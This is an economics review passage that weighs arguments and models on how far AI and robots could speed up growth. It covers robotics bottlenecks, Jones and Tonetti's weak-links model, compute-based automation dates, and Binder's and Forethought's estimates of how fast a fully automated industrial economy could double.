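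The argument depends on the claim that robots have been limited more by their control than by their hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines can do much more when people control them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. A robot does not need a perfect hand either. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and a robot can have tools bolted directly to its arm.

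If a person can do a job by remote control, using a machine's cameras and grippers, then its hardware is good enough for that job. But this provides little evidence about jobs that nobody has done this way, such as fishing a cable through an old wall by feel, or about whether the machine could work quickly enough to be worth buying.

Binder's premise is also demanding. An AI system that can do *all* remote work can do remote jobs that involve steering machines, such as flying a drone, so the conclusion nearly follows from the definition. AI could take over the drafting, coding and bookkeeping that account for most remote pay and still be poor at moving a gripper. Manual wages would then rise as the earlier models describe. Binder accepts that current systems are not close to meeting the premise.

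The shortage of training data for robots is a reason to expect such a gap, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls the cost and slowness of collecting more a significant bottleneck. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* suggests that AI researchers could get round the shortage by designing better learning methods and more realistic simulations for robots to practise in. But they can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, while testing a better robot takes slow, expensive trials in the real world. Progress in software would therefore help robotics, but speed it up less than AI research.

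Robots that have learned one task also tend to fail when the objects or surroundings change. Rivière and Denain considered this the main obstacle in February 2026, ahead of speed. Robots in warehouses were picking up goods with over 99 percent reliability, and one company's machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with 99.4 percent success. These tasks were simple, and people could arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tried harder household tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. For most of them it collected under nine hours of task-specific data, which is very little, but its robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time. No robot had tried to connect the cables inside a desktop computer's case.

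Small failure rates add up over a long job. If a repair has 20 steps, a robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it finishes only 36 percent of repairs. To finish 99 percent, it would have to get each step right 99.95 percent of the time. An AI system that notices its mistakes and tries again needs much less precision, and noticing mistakes is largely cognitive work. But trying again helps less when a mistake is dangerous or hard to undo, such as cracking a gas pipe.

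The evidence supports Binder's view of hardware for a large range of factory and warehouse work, but it doesn't settle when repairs and other work in unfamiliar places will be automated. The obstacles are mostly data, testing and engineering, which more money can buy. A growing reward for automating physical work should therefore shorten the delay, though the need for real-world trials limits by how much.

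### Human hands under AI direction

AI could also raise physical output without any robots. Forethought imagines manual workers wearing phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system can watch their work and advise them at each moment. The AI could also redesign how a factory runs and coordinate thousands of people on one project. Forethought roughly estimates, with little confidence, that physical output might rise about tenfold.

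Forethought's estimate multiplies three possible gains. Studies of individual firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double what most people produce. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better management might triple output. Former office workers might also double the number of people doing manual work. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Output per worker would rise about sixfold at most, because the remaining doubling comes from having more workers.

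Each factor is open to doubt, and the third looks too high. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 63 percent of American jobs cannot be done from home. Moving everyone else into physical work would raise the number of physical workers by a factor of 1.6 in the United States and less than 1.4 in Mexico or Turkey. Some of those people would rather retire or live on savings than do physical work.

The other two factors overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they hire the best workers. These firms also tend to have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't provide. If better management only doubled output, and the workforce grew by a factor of 1.6, the total gain would be about sixfold. Even this estimate assumes that the extra workers have enough tools and materials, that they accept constant monitoring, and that waiting for concrete to dry doesn't hold up the work.

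On the other hand, Forethought's starting point may be too cautious, because people directed by AI might produce more than today's best workers do. Even a gain much smaller than tenfold would matter a great deal, because doubling physical output in the CES economy doubles the ceiling on total output. AI can also direct workers without any advance in robotics.

If AI direction made human workers more productive, it would also make robots harder to sell. When a bricklayer lays three times as many bricks for the same pay, the labour cost of each brick falls by two-thirds, and a robot has to beat that lower cost. AI direction therefore delays robots unless wages rise as fast as output per worker. However, recordings of the workers' movements might provide the data that robot makers lack.

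### Dates that depend on computing

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a preprint from September 2025, starts from Restrepo's model, in which computers can eventually do every job, and assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones. In its numerical example, machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income is 50 percent between those two points and zero afterwards.

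In the example, a kind of work becomes fully automatable once the world has enough computing to replace everyone's labour in it:

years until automation = ln(computing needed / computing available at the start) / growth rate

The preprint assumes 10²² operations a year at the start, growing at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22 percent a year. There are 10⁹ hours of human work to replace. An hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, so the totals needed are 10²³ and 10³⁰. The starting level and the hours of work cancel when one date is subtracted from the other:

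gap = ln(10²¹ / 10¹⁴) / 0.2 = 81 years

The gap therefore follows entirely from assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work and that computing grows by 22 percent a year. That growth rate is far below the recent pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

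| Computing needed for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Gap if computing grows 22% a year | Gap if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 times | 81 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 times | 35 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | 12 years | 3 years |
| The same | None | None |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year can hardly last for 18 years, so the top right figure is too low even if the ratio of ten million is correct. That ratio also has little support. The preprint cites Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) for the computing that robots need, but the essay contains no such figure. It estimates that the whole human brain, which handles both algebra and walking, performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even the upper estimate is less than 4 × 10¹⁹ operations an hour, under a twentieth of what the preprint assumes for physical work.

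Erdil does expect the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later than programming. Like Moravec, he points to evolution, but he attributes the human advantage to algorithms that AI developers have not yet matched. Better algorithms could arrive suddenly or slowly, and the growth rate of computing power does not predict when. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts even that physical work will be automated later. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he contends that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts.

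The dates, though not the gap between them, also depend on a confusion of units. The preprint's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² operations a *second*, but its example uses the same number for a whole *year*. The per-second figure is about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, which at their peak could perform about 3 × 10²² operations a second. A year has more than 30 million seconds, so the example starts with far too little computing. It also has far too little work to replace, since only 500,000 full-time workers could do its 10⁹ hours a year.

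With 10²² operations a second and 150 million workers, physical work would become automatable after about 34 years at the preprint's growth rate, or after seven or eight years at the recent rate. The world would already have about 10,000 times the computing needed to automate cognitive work. People still do a great deal of cognitive work, so either automating an hour of it takes much more computing than the preprint assumes, or something other than computing, such as algorithms and data, is holding automation back.

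## The argument that weak links keep growth slow

Even if machines take over most physical and cognitive work, the tasks they can't do may hold back the whole economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have developed this argument in the most detail. It runs as follows:

1. The tasks in an economy are complements, so σ between them is below 1.
2. People do some of those tasks, and people improve slowly.
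3. However good machines become at everything else, output can therefore rise only to a limit that the human tasks set.
4. Machines take over the human tasks gradually.
5. Growth therefore speeds up gradually, and takes off only when machines do nearly everything.

The table below uses the ceiling formula to show roughly what "nearly everything" means. In this example, σ is 0.3, workers earn 60 percent of income, and machines become infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks, including all those they already do. Output starts at 1.

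| Tasks with infinite output, as a share of income | Output if nobody changes task | Output if all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 16 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 43 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 430 |

If workers all stay in their current tasks, perfectly automating three-quarters of the economy would less than double output. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which 5 percent of tasks always need people. In that future, output would rise 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people become more productive. Jones and Tonetti suggest that tasks such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night might resist automation for decades.

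The figure of 3.6 assumes that the number of people doing the remaining tasks stays fixed. If all the displaced workers learned those tasks and needed no extra equipment, output could rise 43-fold. A permanent weak link rules out endless acceleration, but people could still become extremely rich before it limited further growth.

### Steady growth with endless automation

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, while engines, electric motors and computers took over one kind of work after another. Jones says growth might have slowed without them. Aghion and colleagues showed how automation can continue forever without speeding up growth.

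Suppose, as in Korinek and Suh's model, that machines take over the same fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year. Workers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and if investment keeps pace,

growth of output per worker = growth of people's own productivity + x / (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5 and people never improve, this comes to 2x, the same rate at which wages grew in that model under slow automation. Growth can continue at this rate indefinitely. Each year's automation covers fewer tasks than the last because it is a fixed fraction of the tasks that remain. After 230 years at 1 percent a year, machines would be doing about 90 percent of the tasks that people did at the start.

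Workers can keep the same share of income as automation proceeds, because two effects can cancel out. Each newly automated task moves income to the owners of machines. But the tasks that machines already do keep getting cheaper, and when σ is below 1, their share of spending falls. Because of the cost disease, workers could still earn most of the income in an economy where they do only one task in a hundred.

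Growth explodes in this framework when no human tasks are left. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of machinery produces. Machines build more machines, and

growth of K = investment rate × A − depreciation rate

Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its machines each year and has an A (annual output per unit of machines) of 0.4. It grows by 3 percent a year. If better technology doubles A, the stock of machines grows by 11 percent a year, and if A doubles again, by 27 percent. If machines also do all the research, extra output pays for more research, which raises A further. Income can then become infinite on a finite date in the model, which in practice means that growth continues until something outside the model stops it. Automating research alone can have the same result if new ideas don't become harder to find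 too quickly.

### Looking for signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus tested whether information technology is leading to a singularity, a point after which growth accelerates without limit. If information technology were a good enough substitute for other inputs to cause one, capital's share of income should be rising, computers should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and productivity and wage growth should be speeding up. Only two of his seven tests on American data supported a singularity. Capital's share of income and computers' share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away at the earliest.

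Newer data show much the same pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, capital's share was 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. If it kept rising at its average pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2120. Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000, although investment in them has surged since 2023. Income per person has kept growing at close to its trend rate of 2 percent a year.

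These tests are better at ruling out an imminent singularity than a distant one. In one set of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for near-stagnation are indistinguishable for 75 years.

### What automation did for growth after 1950

Before they simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. People and machines improve at their own rates, and a separate term covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products.

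Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. If a worker and a machine can each pack a crate for $1, a firm that switches to the machine saves nothing that day. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting cheaper at packing crates and the worker hardly improves. For the whole economy,

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

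Total factor productivity in American private business grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into a baseline, which is people's own improvement plus everything else, and a contribution from machines improving faster than people. They estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year and find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Weighted by capital's average 35 percent share of income, that gap accounts for essentially all of the growth.

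In the paper's counterfactual, firms automate no more tasks after 1950, but machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth disappears, which implies that past growth came mostly from giving fast-improving machines more tasks. With σ at 0.3, the output of those machines becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and after that even huge improvements add very little.

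The same exercise gives smaller losses for single industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57 percent of later TFP growth in car-making, 50 percent in retailing and software, and 20 percent in computers.

The 87 percent estimate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti wrote in January 2026 that freezing automation would have removed "essentially all" TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The estimate also depends on σ. In the March version, it is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen if automation had been frozen.

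### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines did

The accounting requires the fraction of tasks that machines did in each decade, but no statistical agency collects this. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each task by each date, then took the average. For private business, the average was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

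The argument depends almost entirely on the estimated rate at which tasks were automated. If the true rate was half as high, the gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation no longer explains past growth. Starting from the same 33 percent in 1950, half the rate would put automation at 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81. Someone reading about an industry probably couldn't tell which of those two figures was right.

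The instructions given to ChatGPT are another reason for doubt. They limit the list to tasks that people did in 1950 and that firms still need today, which excludes work that has appeared since, such as maintaining software. (Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task.) They also include a warning not to neglect tasks that machines now do entirely, which may tilt the list towards automation. The prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that had automated each task, presumably left over from the prompt for agriculture.

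In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In March, they planned to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random error, but people would have to code a sample of tasks independently to find a consistent bias in ChatGPT's answers.

If automation contributed less to past growth than estimated, continuing that automation would also speed growth up less. An overestimate would therefore not by itself support predictions of explosive growth.

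### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In one simulation, machines across the economy improve at the rate seen in private business since 1950, and in the other they improve at the much faster rate seen in the computer industry. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the second "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

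| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Past trends continue** | | |
| Growth of income per person in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income in 2075, compared with constant growth | 1.13 times | 1.15 times |
| **All machines improve like computers** | | |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2050, compared with constant growth | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The May charts give no dates for these numbers, so the table assumes the March dates. The March paper's text puts the 13 percent gain in 2060, but 2075 fits better, because growth that reaches only 2.5 percent in 2075 would leave incomes about 5 percent ahead in 2060.

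In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers, unless some essential tasks always need people. That date comes from a simulation that starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but that growth did not happen. It is safer to read the result as about 40 years after machines in general start improving that fast.

The estimates have changed quickly. The January version had one main scenario, with income 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. By March, the past-trends scenario was slower and the computer scenario had been added. The value of σ also seems to have changed. The January estimates match the March version's estimates for a σ of 0.5, but the March baseline is 0.3, and the version that the blog Bayesian Investor discussed in July uses 0.2.

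Conversable Economist's figure of 19 percent for replacing half of all inputs is probably right, since the formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, though not at σ = 0.3.

Whether growth eventually explodes in these simulations depends on a number called Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more output through research and investment. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

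long-run growth = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

In the March version, Φ is 2.06 if all machines improve like computers and 0.95 if past trends continue. With population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 means that even the past-trends economy would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, though it would take centuries to get close to that rate. If Φ were 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9 percent.

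Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / GDP growth

They assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure chosen by "introspection", and that GDP grows by 3 percent. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ for past trends would be about 1.3 and growth would explode, though by another of their approximations the explosion would take some 170 years to arrive. The long-run predictions are therefore sensitive to these assumptions, but growth starts slowly for a wide range of values of σ, provided that automation starts at its historical pace.

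### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones about the pace of automation. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He thinks that robots that do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030, and that the weak links after that will mostly be things like energy. The value of σ between human tasks and the rest would then hardly matter. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a break caused by recent AI.

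The growth formula suggests that Jones's slow growth comes mostly from the slow pace of automation, whereas McCluskey attributes it almost entirely to the low σ. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases automation's contribution to growth from 2.5 to 4 percent a year. If they take over 20 percent a year, the contribution is 25 percent even at σ = 0.2. This strengthens his case for concentrating on pace. To get 30 percent growth at σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate, and investment would have to keep up.

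He also says that his assumptions should produce his growth forecast if someone put them into Jones's model. Whether they do depends on how productive machines are once they can do all the work, and how fast they improve after that. In one scenario, machines can do everything from 2030, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and each unit of machinery initially produces as much as capital does now (an A of 0.4). Output then grows by about 11 percent a year in 2040 if machines improve at the rate of private business since 1950, or about 27 percent if they improve as fast as computers have. Reaching 30 percent growth by 2040 therefore requires not only replacing every worker but also rapid improvement in the machines, much more investment, or robots that are far cheaper from the start than the workers they replace.

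McCluskey's date for robots, 2030, is the weakest part of the argument. His main evidence for fast automation is the research group METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and he expects the same trend in physical work. But METR's tasks are done on a computer. In early 2026, robots still failed about half of Physical Intelligence's harder household tasks, and most were several times slower than people. McCluskey may be right that training robots depends mostly on money, but that doesn't make 2030 likely.

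Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. For example, two people could agree on when a capable robot will exist and still disagree by decades about when hospitals will use it.

### Missing ways around a bottleneck

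Coey, who warned about the cost disease in 2025, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but doubts that it will change many minds about the future. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that little in the model is specific to AI, and most of the changes Coey proposes would make growth faster.

One change to the model would let inventors aim at bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines by the same proportion at every task, so research can't concentrate on whatever is holding the economy back. This omission matters more when σ is lower. When automated output rises tenfold, the relative reward for improving the remaining human tasks rises tenfold at a σ of 0.5, as it did for physical work, but about 200-fold at 0.3. But inventors have always had some incentive of this kind, so the historical rate of automation already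 reflects their response to it, though it can't reflect their response to price gaps much larger than any in the past.

Coey also suspects that AI will change how hard it is to find new ideas. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI reduced that to fourfold by helping scientists combine earlier work, Φ for the past-trends economy would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey's evidence for such a change is only anecdotal so far. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI research cannot outpace progress in other fields by improving itself.

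Another proposal is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model already treats an AI system that does a task as capital, so adding digital workers changes little unless they multiply faster than ordinary machines or can take on many tasks at once. Both seem plausible for cognitive work. Digital workers need robots to do physical tasks, so the number available for those tasks depends on how quickly factories can build robots.

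The model's most important omission may be that computers never help a person do a task better; they either take it over or have no effect on it. Jones and Tonetti defend this by asking how much better a graduate today is than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. But an electrician whose AI system finds the fault does the remaining work faster, which is the joint production that Coey has in mind. If finding the fault and replacing the wire are treated as separate tasks, the model counts the first as automated, but it still misses cases where advice improves the handwork itself. If AI made people 5 percent better each year at the tasks left to them, instead of 0.5 percent, growth would be 4.5 percentage points higher whatever the value of σ.

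### How strong the complementarity is

Coey doesn't dispute the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and McCluskey sets it aside. Jones and Tonetti support that value with studies of capital and labour, which mostly find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates include automation as well as substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms use more machines partly by automating another task.

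This is a good argument that σ is below 1 for the tasks and prices seen so far. It also partly answers the objection that firms find ways around a shortage given time, because some of what looks like substitution over a decade would count as automation in this model. But it doesn't cover customers who switch to products that need less human work, and Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of substitution between kinds of work range from below 1 to above it. If σ reached 1, the third step of the argument would fail, since unlimited output of even one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti consider that implication absurd and treat it as another reason to set σ below 1. It is a good reason to doubt that σ stays at 1 or more under extreme abundance, but weak evidence about its value over the next tenfold rise in cognitive output.

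### Physical tasks or any tasks

Jones and Tonetti do not separate physical from cognitive work in their equations. Their examples of tasks that are hard to automate include wiring and dementia care, but also negotiating a delicate business deal, which is cognitive, and playing professional sport, which people may always want to see other people do. Conversable Economist adds the limits set by land, natural resources and slow organisational and political change, which better robots would not remove.

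The argument doesn't depend on physical work being especially hard to automate. If AI can do all cognitive tasks but robots lag, the weak links are mostly physical, and growth stays slow until robots improve. If robots become excellent but people still have to approve drugs or decide which research to pursue, those tasks could keep growth slow instead. The historical estimates don't show which case is more likely, because they average over all tasks and end before AI could do much cognitive work.

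An economy with weak links can still have a burst of very fast growth. In the extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, σ is 0.5 and AI automates no physical tasks, yet GDP grows by 15 percent in 2030 and ends up 32 percent higher than without AI. The ceiling limits how far output can rise, but an economy can approach it quickly. Growth would then have to slow unless AI automated physical tasks too.

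Research adds little to that burst. A larger economy spends more on research, but much research needs physical work, and extra ideas accumulate slowly. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

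## The case that physical production can still grow explosively

A country that doubles its factories today needs twice as many workers to run them, and it can't manufacture those workers. If robots and AI could do all the work that production needs, factories could also produce the machines that run them. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines can build more machines, and existing industrial statistics give a rough estimate of that speed.

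### When factories can make workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with a machine that can do anything a person can:

total output = A × machines + B × people

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what a person produces. The number of people is fixed, so as machines multiply, the economy behaves more and more like the Y = AK economy, in which growth needs no new ideas. Today, capital and labour are complements, so extra machines add less and less output unless people also become more productive.

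Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how cheap a machine worker has to be. In a model without any technological progress, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that the economy invests. If s is 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000, which was also their estimate of the cost of enough computing to match a human brain. A high estimate of the brain's computing power would raise the cost to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They left out the robot's body. Adding $30,000 per worker for one would raise the necessary investment rate from 20 to 43 percent.

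Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI development and the economy, combines this kind of growth with several constraints that slow it. Tasks are complements, expanding the capital stock quickly costs extra, and energy and heat limit computing. Users can also add an input with a fixed supply, such as land. The model assumes either that all the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave work for good. Even with these constraints, the default scenario had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. World growth is now around 3 percent a year, so that date looks far too early.

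GATE is also a poor test of whether physical work will hold growth back, because it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. In the model, AI takes over tasks as the computing available to it increases, so the model leaves out delays caused by slow trials or a lack of training data for robots.

### How Britain escaped its dependence on land

Land once limited growth much as labour does now. In 2025 the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson published estimates of English productivity going back to the Middle Ages. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell and fewer people shared the same fields. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent, which in medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter. Instead wages stagnated, then rose more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

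Land rents stayed almost flat as people and capital multiplied, whereas they would have soared if production had still depended on land as heavily as before. Coal is the most likely reason, since a mine takes up far less land than the woods and pastures needed to supply the same energy as firewood and fodder. European cities near coalfields also grew faster than others, but only after 1750.

AI might free production from its dependence on labour in the same way. The comparison is good evidence that an economy can escape a shortage that has held it back for centuries. It is weaker evidence about how fast growth could become, because growth during the Industrial Revolution never came close to 30 percent a year. Labour also has many more uses than land had, and a machine that replaces a welder may not be able to do wiring. If this escape were already happening, labour's share of income should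 be falling sharply, especially in the industries that supply AI, from chip-making to electricity. Across the whole economy, that share has not fallen much in the 2020s.

### An economy that copies itself

Binder uses 2017 data on what American industries bought and owned to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Government input-output tables divide the economy into 402 industries and record what each buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The technical version of his work, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of the industries and adds one for robots and one for computing. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything.

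An economy with only two goods, steel and machines, is enough to show the method. In a year, a machine can either smelt 4 tonnes of steel or assemble 2 new machines, and each new machine contains 2 tonnes of steel. If there are 100 machines, the best plan is for 50 to smelt 200 tonnes and for the other 50 to turn it into 100 new machines. The number of machines then doubles every year. If 60 of them smelted instead, the remaining 40 could assemble only 80 machines, and some of the steel would go to waste. In general,

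maximum growth rate = 1 / (assembly time + steel per machine × smelting time)

where the times are in machine-years per machine and per tonne. Here that is 1/(0.5 + 2 × 0.25), or 100 percent a year. If poorer ore doubled the smelting time, growth would fall to 67 percent. This assumes that new machines start work at the end of the year. If each one started as soon as it was finished, the number would double about every eight months.

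The same calculation for the American economy gives the following doubling times, in months. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it.

| | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Minerals and energy cost more | 16 | 12 | 7 |
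| New capital takes time to build and deliver | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder's headline doubling time of about a year leaves out consumption. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and he argues that they would invest more if new factories didn't need workers. An economy that reinvested half its output would take 20 months to double, roughly twice as long as one that reinvested everything. The bottom row assumes that people consume a little less than half of output. At today's operating hours, the economy would then grow 26 percent a year, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

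Construction delays would only moderately slow the growth of physical production. Builders use materials gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time, or about 13 months for the average large American manufacturing project. If plants ran day and night and everything were reinvested, a 13-month delay for buildings would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to a little over 14.

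The cost of robots matters more than Binder suggests. He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect growth, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's hours. The central estimate assumes that one $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers. At the speeds typical of robots in early 2026, it would replace at most about one. Binder would answer that he assumes an AI system that can control a robot as well as a person can.

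The result holds beyond the United States. Cruder data for 16 rich countries, including the United States, give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years when robots and computing are free. But the calculation assumes full automation. The person who posted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

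### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy produces the wrong mix of goods for growth this fast. Suppose that 90 of the 100 machines in the two-good economy can only smelt and 10 can only assemble. In the first year, the 10 assemblers make 20 new machines, all assemblers, and the total grows by 20 percent. In the second year, the 30 assemblers make 60 more, and the total grows by 50 percent. The total doubles only in the third year, from 180 to 360. The American economy is also short of industries that make capital goods. To grow as fast as possible, it would have to devote 17 percent of its output to machinery instead of 1 percent, and 20 percent to construction instead of 5.

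Binder models this transition with 71 broad industries. In the model, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. Electricity is slow to grow because power stations need a lot of capital and the industry is already large. If electricity is a fair guide to the size of the physical economy, that economy grows by an average of 19 percent a year over the first four years and 41 percent a year over the next two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, several times the number of industrial robots in use today.

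Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery, materials and construction workers, and idle factories would reopen. A household that wanted a new kitchen would compete for builders with companies that expected to double their money in a year or two. The boom would worsen the physical part of the cost disease, which would ease only once the new factories were producing.

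A small start delays such a boom more than it weakens it. Suppose an automated sector can grow at a continuous rate r, needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and receives a fraction f of the existing economy's output as investment each year. Its output matches that of the existing economy after

ln(1 + r × v / f) / r years

With r at 0.6 and v at 2.5, this takes about 4 years if f is 13 percent and 12 years if f is 0.1 percent, so a 130-fold cut in investment triples the time.

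The dates in the transition model assume a planner who knows which industries to expand and in what order. Real investors would have to guess, and many would be wary because earlier booms left them with excess factories. The transition would therefore probably be slower, although military rivalry between countries might speed it up.

### How fast robots could build robots

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how long self-replicating robots would take to double in number. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

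Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints billions by mistake). If all of that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, cutting the doubling time to a year or less. Their other method, based on how soon a robot pays for itself, also gives about a year. However, they conclude in the appendix that the first doublings would take "a few years", so their estimate is less precise than the one-year figure suggests.

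Davidson and Hadshar's calculation also adds less support to Binder's than it seems to. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and both calculations use much the same American data.

The two differ more on what happens next. Binder holds technology fixed, whereas Forethought expects robots to get cheaper as factories gain experience, so their growth rate doubles each time their number has doubled one to five times. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, a thousandfold increase takes a little over five years instead of the ten it would take at a constant growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks or days, since rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that such rates are physically possible,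 but robot production also requires infrastructure such as power stations. Davidson and Hadshar concede that factories and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

### Expensive services and cheap factories

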